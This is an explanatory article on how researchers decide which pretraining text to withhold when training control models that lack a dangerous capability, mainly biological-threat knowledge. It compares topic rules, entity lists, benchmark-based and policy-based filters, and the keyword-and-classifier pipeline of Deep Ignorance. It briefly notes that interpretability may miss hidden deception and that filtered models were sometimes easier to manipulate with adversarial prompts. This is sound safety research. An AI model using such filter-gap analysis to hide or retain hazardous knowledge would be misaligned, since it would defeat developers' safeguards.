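# Choosing which training data to withhold when the target is a dangerous capability

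## Why a never-exposed model needs a rule for what to leave out

A never-exposed control is a language model that researchers train from scratch after withholding the text related to one ability, called the target capability. This is usually a dangerous ability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Researchers use the control as a reference for what a model without the capability looks like, usually to assess a claim that some other model lacks it or has lost it through later treatment. To build a control, they must decide which text to withhold, and different decisions produce different controls.

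### Pretraining and starting from scratch

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which current models have billions. Pretraining determines most of what a model can do. Developers gather a corpus of web pages, books, papers and code, and software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. For each run of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more text. The network learns chemistry and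 French by predicting text that contains them, rather than by being taught them as separate subjects.

Training a model from scratch means starting with random weights, so nothing carries over from an earlier model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that each training update depends on all the updates before it, so the influence of one document spreads into everything that follows. There is no efficient way to compute that influence for a large network and subtract it. The sure way to remove it is to retrain from scratch without the document, which is expensive. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models on 550 billion tokens each to compare filtered and unfiltered biology text. At 6.9 billion weights, those models were small by industry standards.

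### Why a failed search proves little

It would be cheaper to test a finished model for the ability, but a model can answer questions wrongly for reasons other than ignorance. Developers can train it to refuse, or scramble its internal processing of a topic. O'Brien and colleagues used a scrambling technique called circuit breaking on a model pretrained on unfiltered text, and its scores on biology questions related to biological threats fell. When they fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on ordinary Wikipedia text, the suppression quickly wore off. Models pretrained without the relevant documents still scored low after the same fine-tuning, although the two kinds of model had performed similarly before it.

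Searching a network's internals can turn up evidence for a mechanism, but a search that finds nothing leaves the question "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" Nanda (2025) raises this problem for hidden deception in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, but it applies to any ability. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal activity into a dictionary of separate features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that failure to find a clean feature may only reflect the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity setting or dataset. A complete account of the network's workings would settle whether an ability is present, but nobody has one for a large model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from that long-term goal to safety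 work likely to produce results sooner.

Searches can also err in the other direction, by finding something that means less than it seems to. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a network's internal activity to test whether they can recover certain information from it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which probes recovered information with high accuracy even from randomized representations. A high probe score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline.

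Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, show how much the baseline can change the interpretation of a result. They trained image classifiers and then applied several methods meant to make them forget one class of picture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a method that retrains on random labels brought accuracy on the forgotten class down to 0%, but a linear probe could still pick out the class 92.5% of the time. The probe also succeeded 77.4% of the time on a network trained from scratch without the class, only about 15 points lower. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the probe reached 85.2% on the never-exposed network, higher than the 75.0% it reached on the original network that had trained on the class. Features learned from the other pictures are evidently enough to distinguish a new class. Without the network trained from scratch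 for comparison, a reader would have taken all of these scores as traces of forgotten data.

These percentages come from image classifiers and are not direct evidence about language models. Every photograph in the experiment also came with a label, so there was no argument about what to withhold, but work on dangerous capabilities lacks such labels.

### The standard from machine unlearning

Gao and colleagues call retraining without the unwanted data the "gold standard", a phrase from machine unlearning, the field that tries to remove the influence of training data from finished models. The usual source for the standard is Bourtoule and colleagues, who were motivated by privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask a company to erase their data, and a model trained on that data may have memorized some of it. Bourtoule and colleagues ask the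 company to produce a model that could plausibly have resulted from training without that person's records.

Write D for the training corpus, A for the training procedure and S for the records to delete. The reference is then a model drawn from

A(D without S).

The word "drawn" is needed because training is random. The starting weights and the order of the data change from run to run, so one corpus gives a distribution of possible models. Bourtoule and colleagues count an unlearning method as successful when the models it produces have exactly the same distribution as the retrained ones, so two models with different weights can both be correct.

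Exact equality is a great deal to ask of a large network, and most later work relaxes it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a common version. Let U be the model after unlearning. For every set B of possible models,

P(U is in B) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D without S) is in B) + δ,

and the inequality must also hold with the two models swapped. The numbers ε and δ set the tolerance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, neither procedure may be more than about 10.5% likelier than the other to produce a model of any given kind. Other papers measure closeness differently, but the thing to be close to stays the same: *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines its retrained model as the training procedure applied to the retained data, just as Bourtoule and colleagues did seven years earlier.

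When a person asks a company to delete their documents, the request specifies S, the data to leave out. Retraining without S may cost too much, but everybody agrees on which model it would produce. A request to remove a capability doesn't specify which data to leave out.

### What goes wrong when nobody supplies the list

Removing only a sample S of clearly dangerous text from the training data D can leave the capability in the retrained model, A(D without S). Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset of shapes, from which someone deletes two circles and a star. The retrained model still classifies the deleted circles correctly because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the deleted star because few other stars remain. This is the right result for a privacy request, since the company promised only to remove the influence of those particular records.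 But the model can't serve as a control for "no knowledge of circles".

Triantafillou and colleagues therefore distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of the listed examples, from "unlearning", which removes the whole behaviour those examples represent. The reference for unlearning is a model trained without S_full, the complete set of examples in D that capture the behaviour. They concede that S_full may be impossible to specify in practice. For very general abilities (their example is edge detection in images), there may be no natural set to remove.

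Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, attribute the difficulty to policy. They write that a request to forget harmful chemistry "requires choosing a boundary", which could cover only step-by-step weapons instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. The boundary cannot be determined from the training data, because it depends on what someone wants the model to be unable to do. The problem arises even with single facts. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, note that the material to keep is every fact that does not overlap with the target, and that existing datasets do not mark in any detail where the target ends.

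Yoon and colleagues conclude that removing a capability is not machine unlearning and should go by another name. They have a point about the name, and also about the evidence, since a low score on dangerous questions does not show that a model matches a retrained one. But capability research can still use a retrained reference. If the target rests on a policy, researchers can write the policy down, apply it to the corpus and train a model on what remains. That model is a reference only for the policy they chose, and someone with a different policy can fairly object that it is the wrong one.

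### Notation for a chosen boundary

Some notation keeps the choices visible. Divide the corpus D into units x, each a document, a passage or a single token. A scorer s, which may be a keyword list or a trained classifier, gives each unit a number s(x) for how closely it relates to the target capability. Fix a threshold t. The withheld set is

S = every unit x in D with s(x) ≥ t.

Taking S out leaves a shorter corpus, and a model trained on less text may be weaker for that reason alone. Researchers therefore add replacement data R, so that the control trains for as long as the ordinary model it will be compared with. The control is a model drawn from

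A(D without S, plus R).

The definition of the capability affects the formula indirectly, through the scorer, because somebody had to choose the keywords or label the examples used to train the classifier. The control therefore depends on the definition, the scorer, the unit of removal and the threshold, which together make up the boundary, and on R. Two research groups could start from the same corpus and the same worry about biological weapons, but one might withhold weapons literature and the other most of virology. Each could reasonably call the resulting model never-exposed. An unlearned model might match one of these controls and differ widely from the other.

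### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure a filter's mistakes. Precision is the share of withheld text that belongs to the target, and recall is the share of target text that the filter withholds.

Suppose a corpus holds a million documents, of which 1,000 belong to the target. The filter withholds 3,000 documents, including 900 of the 1,000. Precision is 900/3,000, or 30%, and recall is 900/1,000, or 90%. The control also loses the other 2,100 withheld documents, which are harmless and many of which probably cover adjacent subjects such as general biology. The 100 target documents the filter missed are the residual exposure, and the control trains on them.

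Precision and recall both depend on a prior decision about which documents "truly belong" to the target. If the same 3,000 documents are withheld, but a broader definition counts 6,000 documents as target, including 2,700 of those withheld, precision rises to 90% and recall drops to 45%. The control model's weights haven't changed, but the filter that was wasteful and fairly thorough under the narrower definition has now left more than half of the target documents in the training data.

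Real filters can be just as lopsided. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 44% precision and 98% recall for the hazardous-biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues, so more than half of what it flags is harmless by the classifier's own definition.

### Two benchmarks

Precision and recall measure how well the filter works, but researchers mostly use question sets to evaluate the trained model. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions are a proxy because they test factual knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself, and not the practical and laboratory skills that an actual attempt would need.

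MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a general multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law and history to college biology. Researchers use it to check whether a model has kept its other knowledge, and they sometimes score the biology subjects separately.

A model compared with a never-exposed control should match the control's WMDP score rather than score as low as possible. A lower WMDP score is usually read as more forgetting, and a higher MMLU score as less collateral damage. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) still reads them that way. But a control could beat the 25% expected from random guessing on four options, either by reasoning from the general biology left in its corpus or by using a shortcut. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, with no biology involved. Yoon and colleagues make the same point about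 forgetting scores in general, noting that a retrained model may still get some answers partly right, and that a model that refuses everything scores lower but resembles the retrained model less.

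## Turning a capability into a written rule for labelling text

Before researchers can build a scorer, they need a rule that a human or machine labeller can use to decide which text belongs to the target. People fear an event, such as an engineered epidemic, but documents aren't labelled with the events they might help cause. Someone has to identify the abilities the event would require, then the knowledge a person or model would need to have those abilities, and finally describe that knowledge in words a labeller can apply to a page of text.

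### From a feared outcome to an instruction

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, documented most of these steps when they wrote the WMDP questions. In biology, their main concern was the release of a transmissible agent that could cause a pandemic. They divided an attacker's work into stages: forming a plan, designing, building and testing the agent, then learning from the tests and trying again. They then chose subjects in which knowledge would help at these stages. Planning led them to the history of biological attacks, for example, and building led them to laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses. The result was six categories of question:

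- dual-use virology, or research on viruses that could serve either medicine or an attacker
- bioweapons and bioterrorism, including the history of past attacks
- reverse genetics and easy editing, which covers methods for reconstructing and altering viruses
- enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, or research that makes existing pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease
- viral vector research, on viruses engineered to carry genes into cells
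- expanding access, on developments that make pathogens easier to obtain

This list reflects judgements about value as well as danger. Doctors use viral vectors to deliver gene therapies, but Li and colleagues included the subject because they thought the public would gain little from wide access to it, a judgement a gene therapist might dispute. Viral vectors account for 345 of the 1,520 biology questions in one version of the benchmark.

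Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: general biology (which they want models to keep), expert subjects such as advanced virology, and weapons instructions. Their WMDP benchmark covers the expert level, because questions about weapons instructions would spread those instructions. They expect a model that lacks expert knowledge to also lack much of what builds on it. A withheld set modelled on WMDP therefore includes a good deal of legitimate research by design.

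For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues went as far as writing a labelling instruction. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for a list of security phrases. A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10, and they kept those that scored 9 or higher. The instruction counts a passage as offensive if it has enough procedural detail or code for a reader to carry out an operation. A textbook or other resource doesn't count if it lacks that detail "by itself". The rule would therefore miss two passages that each give half a procedure, though a model trained on both might learn the whole. A strict test suits Li and colleagues' purpose, because they wanted clear examples for an unlearning method. Someone building a never-exposed control would want a looser test, because whatever it misses stays in the training data.

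### Topics and named entities

The simplest kind of rule names a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the adjacent knowledge to keep. They used medicine as a stand-in because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

Rathi and Radford needed a long definition even for a subject as familiar as medicine. They based it mostly on the topics in three collections of medical exam questions, and focused on information that could be useful in a clinic. Their rule includes symptoms, diagnoses and treatments, the medical and pharmaceutical industries, medical devices and procedures, and human physiology. It also includes virology, immunology, pathology, neurology and medical genetics. It leaves out psychiatry and psychology, public health and epidemiology,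 pregnancy and childcare, cosmetic surgery, healthcare policy, wellness, and animal behaviour.

A doctor would find some of these boundaries odd. The rule includes neurology but excludes psychiatry, although an article on dementia could belong to either. It also excludes "non-medical" genetics and "non-medical" mentions of anatomy, which helps only a labeller who already knows what counts as medical. This hardly matters for the experiment, since Rathi and Radford needed a consistent target and published the one they used. But a model trained on data filtered by their rule is a control for clinical medicine roughly as examiners test it, and it may still know a good deal about how epidemics spread.

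Topic rules are good at finding text that is openly about the subject, and they don't require the labeller to judge harm. Because they ignore harm, they withhold harmless text along with harmful text. They also miss useful material in text about other subjects, such as a laboratory technique described in a paper about crop plants.

A list of named entities, such as particular pathogens or chemicals, takes less work to apply. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compiled names connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and scored each document by how densely those names occurred in it. Such a list finds text that uses the expected names, whatever the text is for, but misses a procedure that refers to its material by an unlisted synonym or only by description. Adding the list to a trained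 classifier did not consistently improve their results, perhaps because the classifier already flagged most of the documents containing the names.

### Taking a benchmark as the rule

O'Brien and colleagues used performance on WMDP-Bio as their target instead of writing their own definition. Under the heading "Specification Challenges", they acknowledge that a real deployment needs precise boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and that drawing them usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit. They say that they "do not confront this challenge". They built their keyword list from 24,453 documents that Li and colleagues, the WMDP team, had collected as examples of what to forget. Li and colleagues say that this collection includes the papers they used to write the benchmark's questions.

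A filter built this way lowered WMDP-Bio scores, as expected. But because the same reading list shaped both the filter and the test, the score is weaker evidence about biological threats in general. If the question writers left a subject out, perhaps because it was too sensitive to publish, a labeller following the benchmark has no particular reason to withhold text about it, and scores on the benchmark won't show that the text stayed in. Still, because the questions are public, two groups can compare their controls without first agreeing on what a biological weapons capability consists of.

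Benchmarks also influence work that starts from a written policy. Chen and colleagues had such a policy but no labelled documents on which to test their classifiers. So they had a language model write harmful examples by answering WMDP questions, and harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU.

### Written policies of prohibited content

A written policy describes the prohibited content in sentences, and the labeller judges each text against them. With a policy, the labeller can distinguish a usable procedure from a passing mention, which isn't possible with only a topic or a list of names. Chen and colleagues call their policy a constitution. In one version of their filter, they gave it to a large language model as a prompt, and in another they trained a smaller model on labelled examples.

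The prompted model did slightly better on the artificial test documents, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.96 against 0.94 for the smaller model. On real pretraining text, the smaller model did better. Filtering with it alone reduced performance on the weapons-related questions, but when Chen and colleagues added the prompted model as a second step, performance rose slightly above that of a model trained without filtering. They suggest that real documents differ from the artificial ones and that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt. If the second explanation is right, the labelled examples contain part of the definition that nobody managed to write down, and reproducing the control would require the examples as well as the policy.

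Instructions for doubtful cases can change how a lot of text is labelled. O'Brien and colleagues instructed their labelling model to flag any document that matched at least one item on a list, to flag borderline text, and to lean towards flagging technical text about COVID. They understandably redacted the list from the published prompt, so outsiders can read the instructions for doubtful cases without knowing which items they apply to. Large developers have disclosed less. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how.

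### Excluding a source or a period

Many biological models train on genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. Databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, so developers can exclude a whole class of organisms without judging each sequence. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues did this when they trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, as described in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

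Brixi and colleagues then checked whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses, and the probabilities it gave to mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins functioned in experiments. Other developers have used similar rules. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the team behind ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral sequences and select agents, which are pathogens and toxins under special US government regulation. *Protein Set Transformer* introduces a model that is trained on viruses. Its developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans.

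The checks on Evo 2 lack a comparison because nobody knows how well it would have done on these viruses without the exclusion, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They made this comparison for a family of protein models by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same size. They defined six nested sets of proteins to exclude. The narrowest contains only influenza A, and the sets widen to include viral pathogens of concern, then viruses that infect humans, viruses that infect eukaryotes, and all viruses. The widest adds non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

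Maiwald and colleagues trained models on the data left after each of the four widest exclusions. For the models with 650 million weights, excluding human-infecting viruses removed 0.11% of the database and raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. The widest exclusion removed 4.8%, about 42 times as much, and raised the loss by 0.161. When they excluded only some viruses, the damage was mostly limited to the families they had removed. They trained each model only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that a rule based on source can remove an ability fairly selectively.

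Source rules are easy to state and audit, but they depend on the database being correct, and Maiwald and colleagues had to make some corrections by hand. The larger gap is that these rules miss the same information in other forms, so a model that reads prose could learn about an excluded virus from a journal article. Evo 2's exclusion covers only viruses, not disease-causing bacteria.

Researchers can also exclude everything after a date. *AntigenLM* (2026) describes a model of influenza evolution trained only on sequences collected before February 2022, because a forecast means little if the model has already trained on the outcome. Applied to text, a date rule would withhold everything about a technique invented after the cutoff, including discussions that no topic list anticipated, but also all unrelated text from the same period. It would leave in whatever had already been published about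 older techniques. A date rule therefore suits a software flaw disclosed on a known day much better than it suits virology.

### Grading data by hazard

The rules so far sort text into two groups, withheld and kept. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which grade pathogen data by what an AI system could learn from it.

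| Level | What a model could learn | Example of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | The vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Genome and protein sequences |
| 2 | Properties such as host range and persistence in the environment, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Sequences annotated with their function |
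| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for viruses likely to infect humans | Laboratory measurements of these properties |
| 4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, for viruses that could cause human pandemics | Measurements on enhanced variants |

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for governing certain biological data, and that its proponents want most such data to stay open. The framework would put no restrictions on access to newly created data at level 0 and tighter ones at each level above it. A developer could use the same levels to decide what to withhold from training, and could build a series of controls by moving the cutoff from level to level. Bloomfield and colleagues say the researchers endorsed data controls in general, and they call their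 own examples for each level preliminary.

Bloomfield and colleagues also state the assumptions behind the grading. One is that data gives a model abilities closely related to what the data describes. Another is that measurements of what a virus does are more hazardous than its sequence alone, because biology is too complex and noisy to predict a virus's behavior from its sequence. They note that several existing models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can generalize well enough from sequences, the levels will need revision.

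The protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues are relevant to the first assumption. They found that damage stayed mostly within the excluded virus families, as the levels would predict for sequence data. Their filters removed sequences but not functional measurements, so the results don't show whether functional data deserves the higher grades.

### Knowledge, skill and propensity

Any of these rules can also fail because the target is not the kind of thing a labeller can find in text. Knowledge consists of facts, such as the name of a virus's receptor. A skill is the ability to do something, such as find the fault in a program. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests.

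Knowledge is the easiest to label, because a labeller can often point to the sentence that states the fact. Skills are harder to label. Of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions in WMDP, 1,090 test whether a model can interpret low-level machine instructions, program functions or network traffic. Ordinary programming text also teaches these skills, so a rule that withheld everything contributing to them would withhold much of the text about computing. Li and colleagues warn that even a model with a high WMDP score may lack the reasoning needed to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps.

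Maiwald and colleagues found that a skill can partly survive the removal of its most obvious source from the training data. They took a protein model with 3 billion weights that had trained without viral proteins or their close relatives, and fine-tuned it to predict the effects of mutations, using measurements from non-viral proteins only. On viral proteins, the correlation between its ranking of mutations and the laboratory ranking rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, and its final correlation was 0.091 higher, so it had learned something from the viral sequences that the filtered model did not learn from the permitted data.

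O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. They doubt that it works for propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, since a model needs no precise facts to show either. To support the claim about knowledge, they cite their own biology models, whose scores stayed low through fine-tuning, and similar findings by Lee and colleagues (2025) in smaller models.

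On the other side, O'Brien and colleagues cite Maini and colleagues (2025) and a different Li and colleagues (2025), who filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. Both groups then gave their models safety training, and found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain adversarial prompts than the unfiltered ones. They proposed that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on the models from Maini and colleagues, and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

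Rathi and Radford describe more mixed results for toxicity. In earlier work, training on less toxic text made models less toxic but also harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. In their own medical experiment, models trained with individual tokens removed did not have this problem, and learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Models filtered by whole documents did slightly worse.

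These results fit the conjecture but don't isolate the cause, because the studies used different models, corpora and attacks. The work on knowledge mainly measured what models could answer, while the work on toxicity measured how they behaved under pressure. Filtering one corpus for both kinds of target and applying the same tests would be a fairer comparison. The conjecture also offers little guidance on skills, which need more than a few precise facts but are not tendencies either.

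### Three hard cases

Different rules would give different labels to a review article, written for vaccine researchers, on how a family of viruses enters human cells. A labeller using Rathi and Radford's definition would withhold it, because virology counts as medical. A rule based on WMDP-Bio would probably withhold it too, especially if it included an instruction to flag borderline text. In practice, the filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. A policy that prohibits only usable procedures would keep the virus review. The Biosecurity Data Levels would also keep it, as long as it is ordinary prose with no restricted data attached, because everything they don't list belongs to level 0.

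A debugging tutorial raises a different problem. Li and colleagues' search phrases for offensive security include "dynamic analysis", which means studying a program while it runs, and JTAG, an interface that engineers use to test circuit boards. The search could easily return a tutorial on either, and the labelling model would then have to decide whether the tutorial gives clear instructions for offensive operations. It certainly gives clear instructions, and an attacker could follow them. The answer depends on whether "offensive" refers to the author's purpose or to any possible use, and the labelling instruction leaves that unclear.

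A newspaper report of an attack with a biological agent may name the agent in every paragraph, so a named-entity list would give it a high score. The report might also answer a question in WMDP-Bio, which covers the history of bioterrorism, and a benchmark rule would then label it as part of the target. A policy against usable procedures would keep the report in the training data, since it explains nothing that a reader could carry out. A date rule would keep or withhold it based only on its publication date.

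O'Brien and colleagues' filter also removed a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. These are mistakes under any reasonable definition of a biological threat. A more accurate scorer would avoid them, but it would not help with the attack report until someone decided which definition to apply.

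## How documents are scored: keyword lists, classifiers and their training examples

People can label thousands of documents by hand, but O'Brien and colleagues had more than 400 million to sort for *Deep Ignorance*. A large language model could apply a written rule to each document, but this would be very expensive. Developers therefore use cheaper scorers, mainly keyword lists and small classifiers, which they build from labelled examples. *Deep Ignorance* is one of the fullest public accounts of such a scorer and of the models trained on the data it filtered.

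### The paired models

O'Brien and colleagues compared models that differ only in their training text. They trained each model, which has 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens, about 410 million documents, came from DCLM, a public collection of English web pages. The last 50 billion were for an "annealing" stage, in which developers reset the learning rate (the size of each weight update) and switch to more specialised text. Half of this text was more web pages, and the rest included scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and question-and-answer collections.

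The annealing text contained extra science because O'Brien and colleagues wanted the unfiltered model to do reasonably well on WMDP-Bio. If it had scored no higher than the control, the comparison would have been useless. They stopped once the unfiltered model reached about 50% accuracy and used the rest of their computing budget for filtered versions. A $476,000 contract covered all the pretraining runs.

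The filtered models have the same architecture and settings. Filtering shortened the corpus, so these models trained on slightly more than one pass through the remaining text to reach 550 billion tokens. The main comparison is between a strong filter and a weak filter. The strong filter used only a keyword list and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining text the same way, but in the annealing stage a classifier also reviewed the documents the list had flagged, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

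O'Brien and colleagues scored the models on two versions of WMDP-Bio designed to limit guessing. For the first, they gave three other language models the answer options without the questions and dropped the 405 questions that all three still got right, leaving 868. In the second, the cloze version, the tested model never receives the list of options, and its score comes from comparing the probabilities it gives to the four answers. Filtering lowered scores to about chance on the cloze version and part of the way to chance on the first.

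Lack of practice with the exam format explains little of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. To check whether the filter had lowered scores by removing exam-style text, O'Brien and colleagues trained one model of each kind further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they had first screened with the keyword list. Both models gained about two percentage points, so the gap stayed about the same.

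### Building the keyword list

The labels came from Li and colleagues, who supplied 24,453 papers to forget and 66,360 general biology papers to keep. O'Brien and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, the papers to forget and prompted it to list technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. The prompt excluded words that COVID had made common, such as "lockdown". In a second round, Llama checked whether each term by itself was relevant to biological risk. The study's main text lists all 24,453 papers as the source of the terms, but an appendix lists only the 15,231 in the training split. Using only the training split would make the test fairer, because the list would contain no terms taken from the test papers.

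A frequency rule then shortened the list. A term stayed if target papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers, so a term that occurred in 100 papers could stay even if 60 of them were general biology. This requirement is loose because target papers make up about 27% of the two collections combined. A term equally common in both would reach 27%, and one that just reaches 40% is only about 1.8 times as common in target papers as in the others. O'Brien and colleagues chose 40% by trying several values on validation data.

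The final list has 6,178 terms. A random sample of 100 includes the names of several viruses, but also "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme that molecular biologists routinely use to copy DNA.

A program counts how many listed terms each document contains. Documents with fewer than two stay in the corpus, as about 92% of the web pages did. The program sends documents with two or more to the classifier, or removes them if the developer has switched the classifier off. Looking up words takes very little computation. Even the version of the pipeline that used the most computation, including Llama and the classifier, added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model.

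### Training the classifier

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text rather than writing it. It gives each document a probability of belonging to the target, and the pipeline removes those above a low threshold. ModernBERT can process 8,192 tokens at once, so the program splits longer documents into chunks, and one chunk above the threshold is enough to remove the whole document. (Rathi and Radford score individual tokens instead.)

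Li and colleagues' labelled documents were almost all scientific papers, whereas most of the corpus consists of web pages. A classifier trained only on papers might miss the same information in a lecture or a news article. O'Brien and colleagues took three steps to broaden the examples. They had a smaller Llama model rewrite every target paper, and a sample of the general biology papers, as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They added documents on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law as examples of text to keep. (Material on hacking therefore counted as harmless, because the target was biology.) They also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web pages that the keyword list had flagged. The resulting training set looked like this:

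| Source of the examples | Target | Not target |
|---|---|---|
| Documents labelled by Li and colleagues | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Llama's rewrites | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

About two-thirds of the target examples are rewrites, and fewer than 10% are real web pages. The rewrites vary much more in format than in vocabulary, because the prompts for lectures and articles required the model to keep all technical terminology. The web pages also use technical terms, since each had to contain at least two listed terms to be sampled. The classifier therefore trained on few, if any, target documents that avoid technical terms, such as a forum post that describes a laboratory method in everyday words. The keyword list would probably not flag such a post, so the classifier would never score it.

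The harmless examples also have a gap. Li and colleagues used keywords to keep biosecurity topics out of their general biology collection. This makes the two collections easy to tell apart, but it excludes many harmless papers that use virology terms, which are the papers a classifier most needs to learn to keep. The 53,051 harmless web pages partly fill the gap because they all contain listed terms.

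Some of the filter's errors are predictable given its training set. Random samples of the documents the weak filter removed from the annealing text include a study of gene regulation in hepatitis B patients, a report on lung transplant rejection in mice and a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentions drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the translation exercises were wrongly removed because the classifier was trained only on English.

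### What the precision figure measures

O'Brien and colleagues tested the keyword list on documents they had held back from training. On the papers and rewrites alone, its recall was 98.02% and its precision 58.28%. When they added the web pages, recall was 98.21% and precision fell to 44.02%. This broader test set has 30,330 documents, of which 10,809 are target and 19,521 are not. These figures are enough to work out how many harmless documents the list flagged:

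- target documents flagged: 0.9821 × 10,809 ≈ 10,616
- all documents flagged: 10,616 ÷ 0.4402 ≈ 24,116
- non-target documents flagged: 24,116 − 10,616 = 13,500
- share of non-target documents flagged: 13,500 ÷ 19,521 ≈ 69%

On the pretraining corpus, however, the list flagged only 8.42% of all documents, so it must have flagged a far smaller share of the harmless ones than the 69% it flagged in the test set. The harmless documents in the test set are evidently much more like the target than those in the corpus. Precision depends on the mix of documents as well as on the filter, so we can't infer from the 44% precision on the test set what share of the text removed from the corpus belonged to the target.

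Even the fall from 58% to 44% results from how O'Brien and colleagues chose the web pages. The same calculation for the narrower test set gives about 6,864 false alarms, 6,636 fewer than for the broader set, which contains 6,637 more pages labelled as harmless. The list must therefore have flagged practically all of those additional pages. The sample included only pages that the list had already flagged, which made this result inevitable and also guaranteed 100% recall on the target pages.

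Llama's labels give a better estimate of precision on the corpus. Across the training, validation and test sets, Llama labelled 74,865 flagged web pages and classed 8,538 of them, or 11%, as belonging to the target. If those pages are typical, only about one in nine of the web pages that the keyword list removed belonged to the target. The true share may be lower, because the labelling instructions favoured flagging.

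The 44% and 98% describe the keyword list, not the classifier, as Shilov and colleagues report. They also link these figures, which come from the test set, to the removal of over 8% of the training data, which is a result from the corpus. The conclusion that more than half of the removed text was harmless probably understates the harmless share.

Recall on the corpus is harder to estimate, because someone would have to label documents that the filter let through. The pretraining text contains about 375 million of these. At 11% precision, the keyword list removed roughly 3.9 million target documents. If one in a thousand of the remaining documents were also target documents, the models would have trained on 375,000 of them and recall would be about 91%. If the rate were one in a hundred, they would have trained on 3.75 million and recall would be about 51%. Labelling a random sample of a few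 thousand remaining documents would be enough to tell these cases apart.

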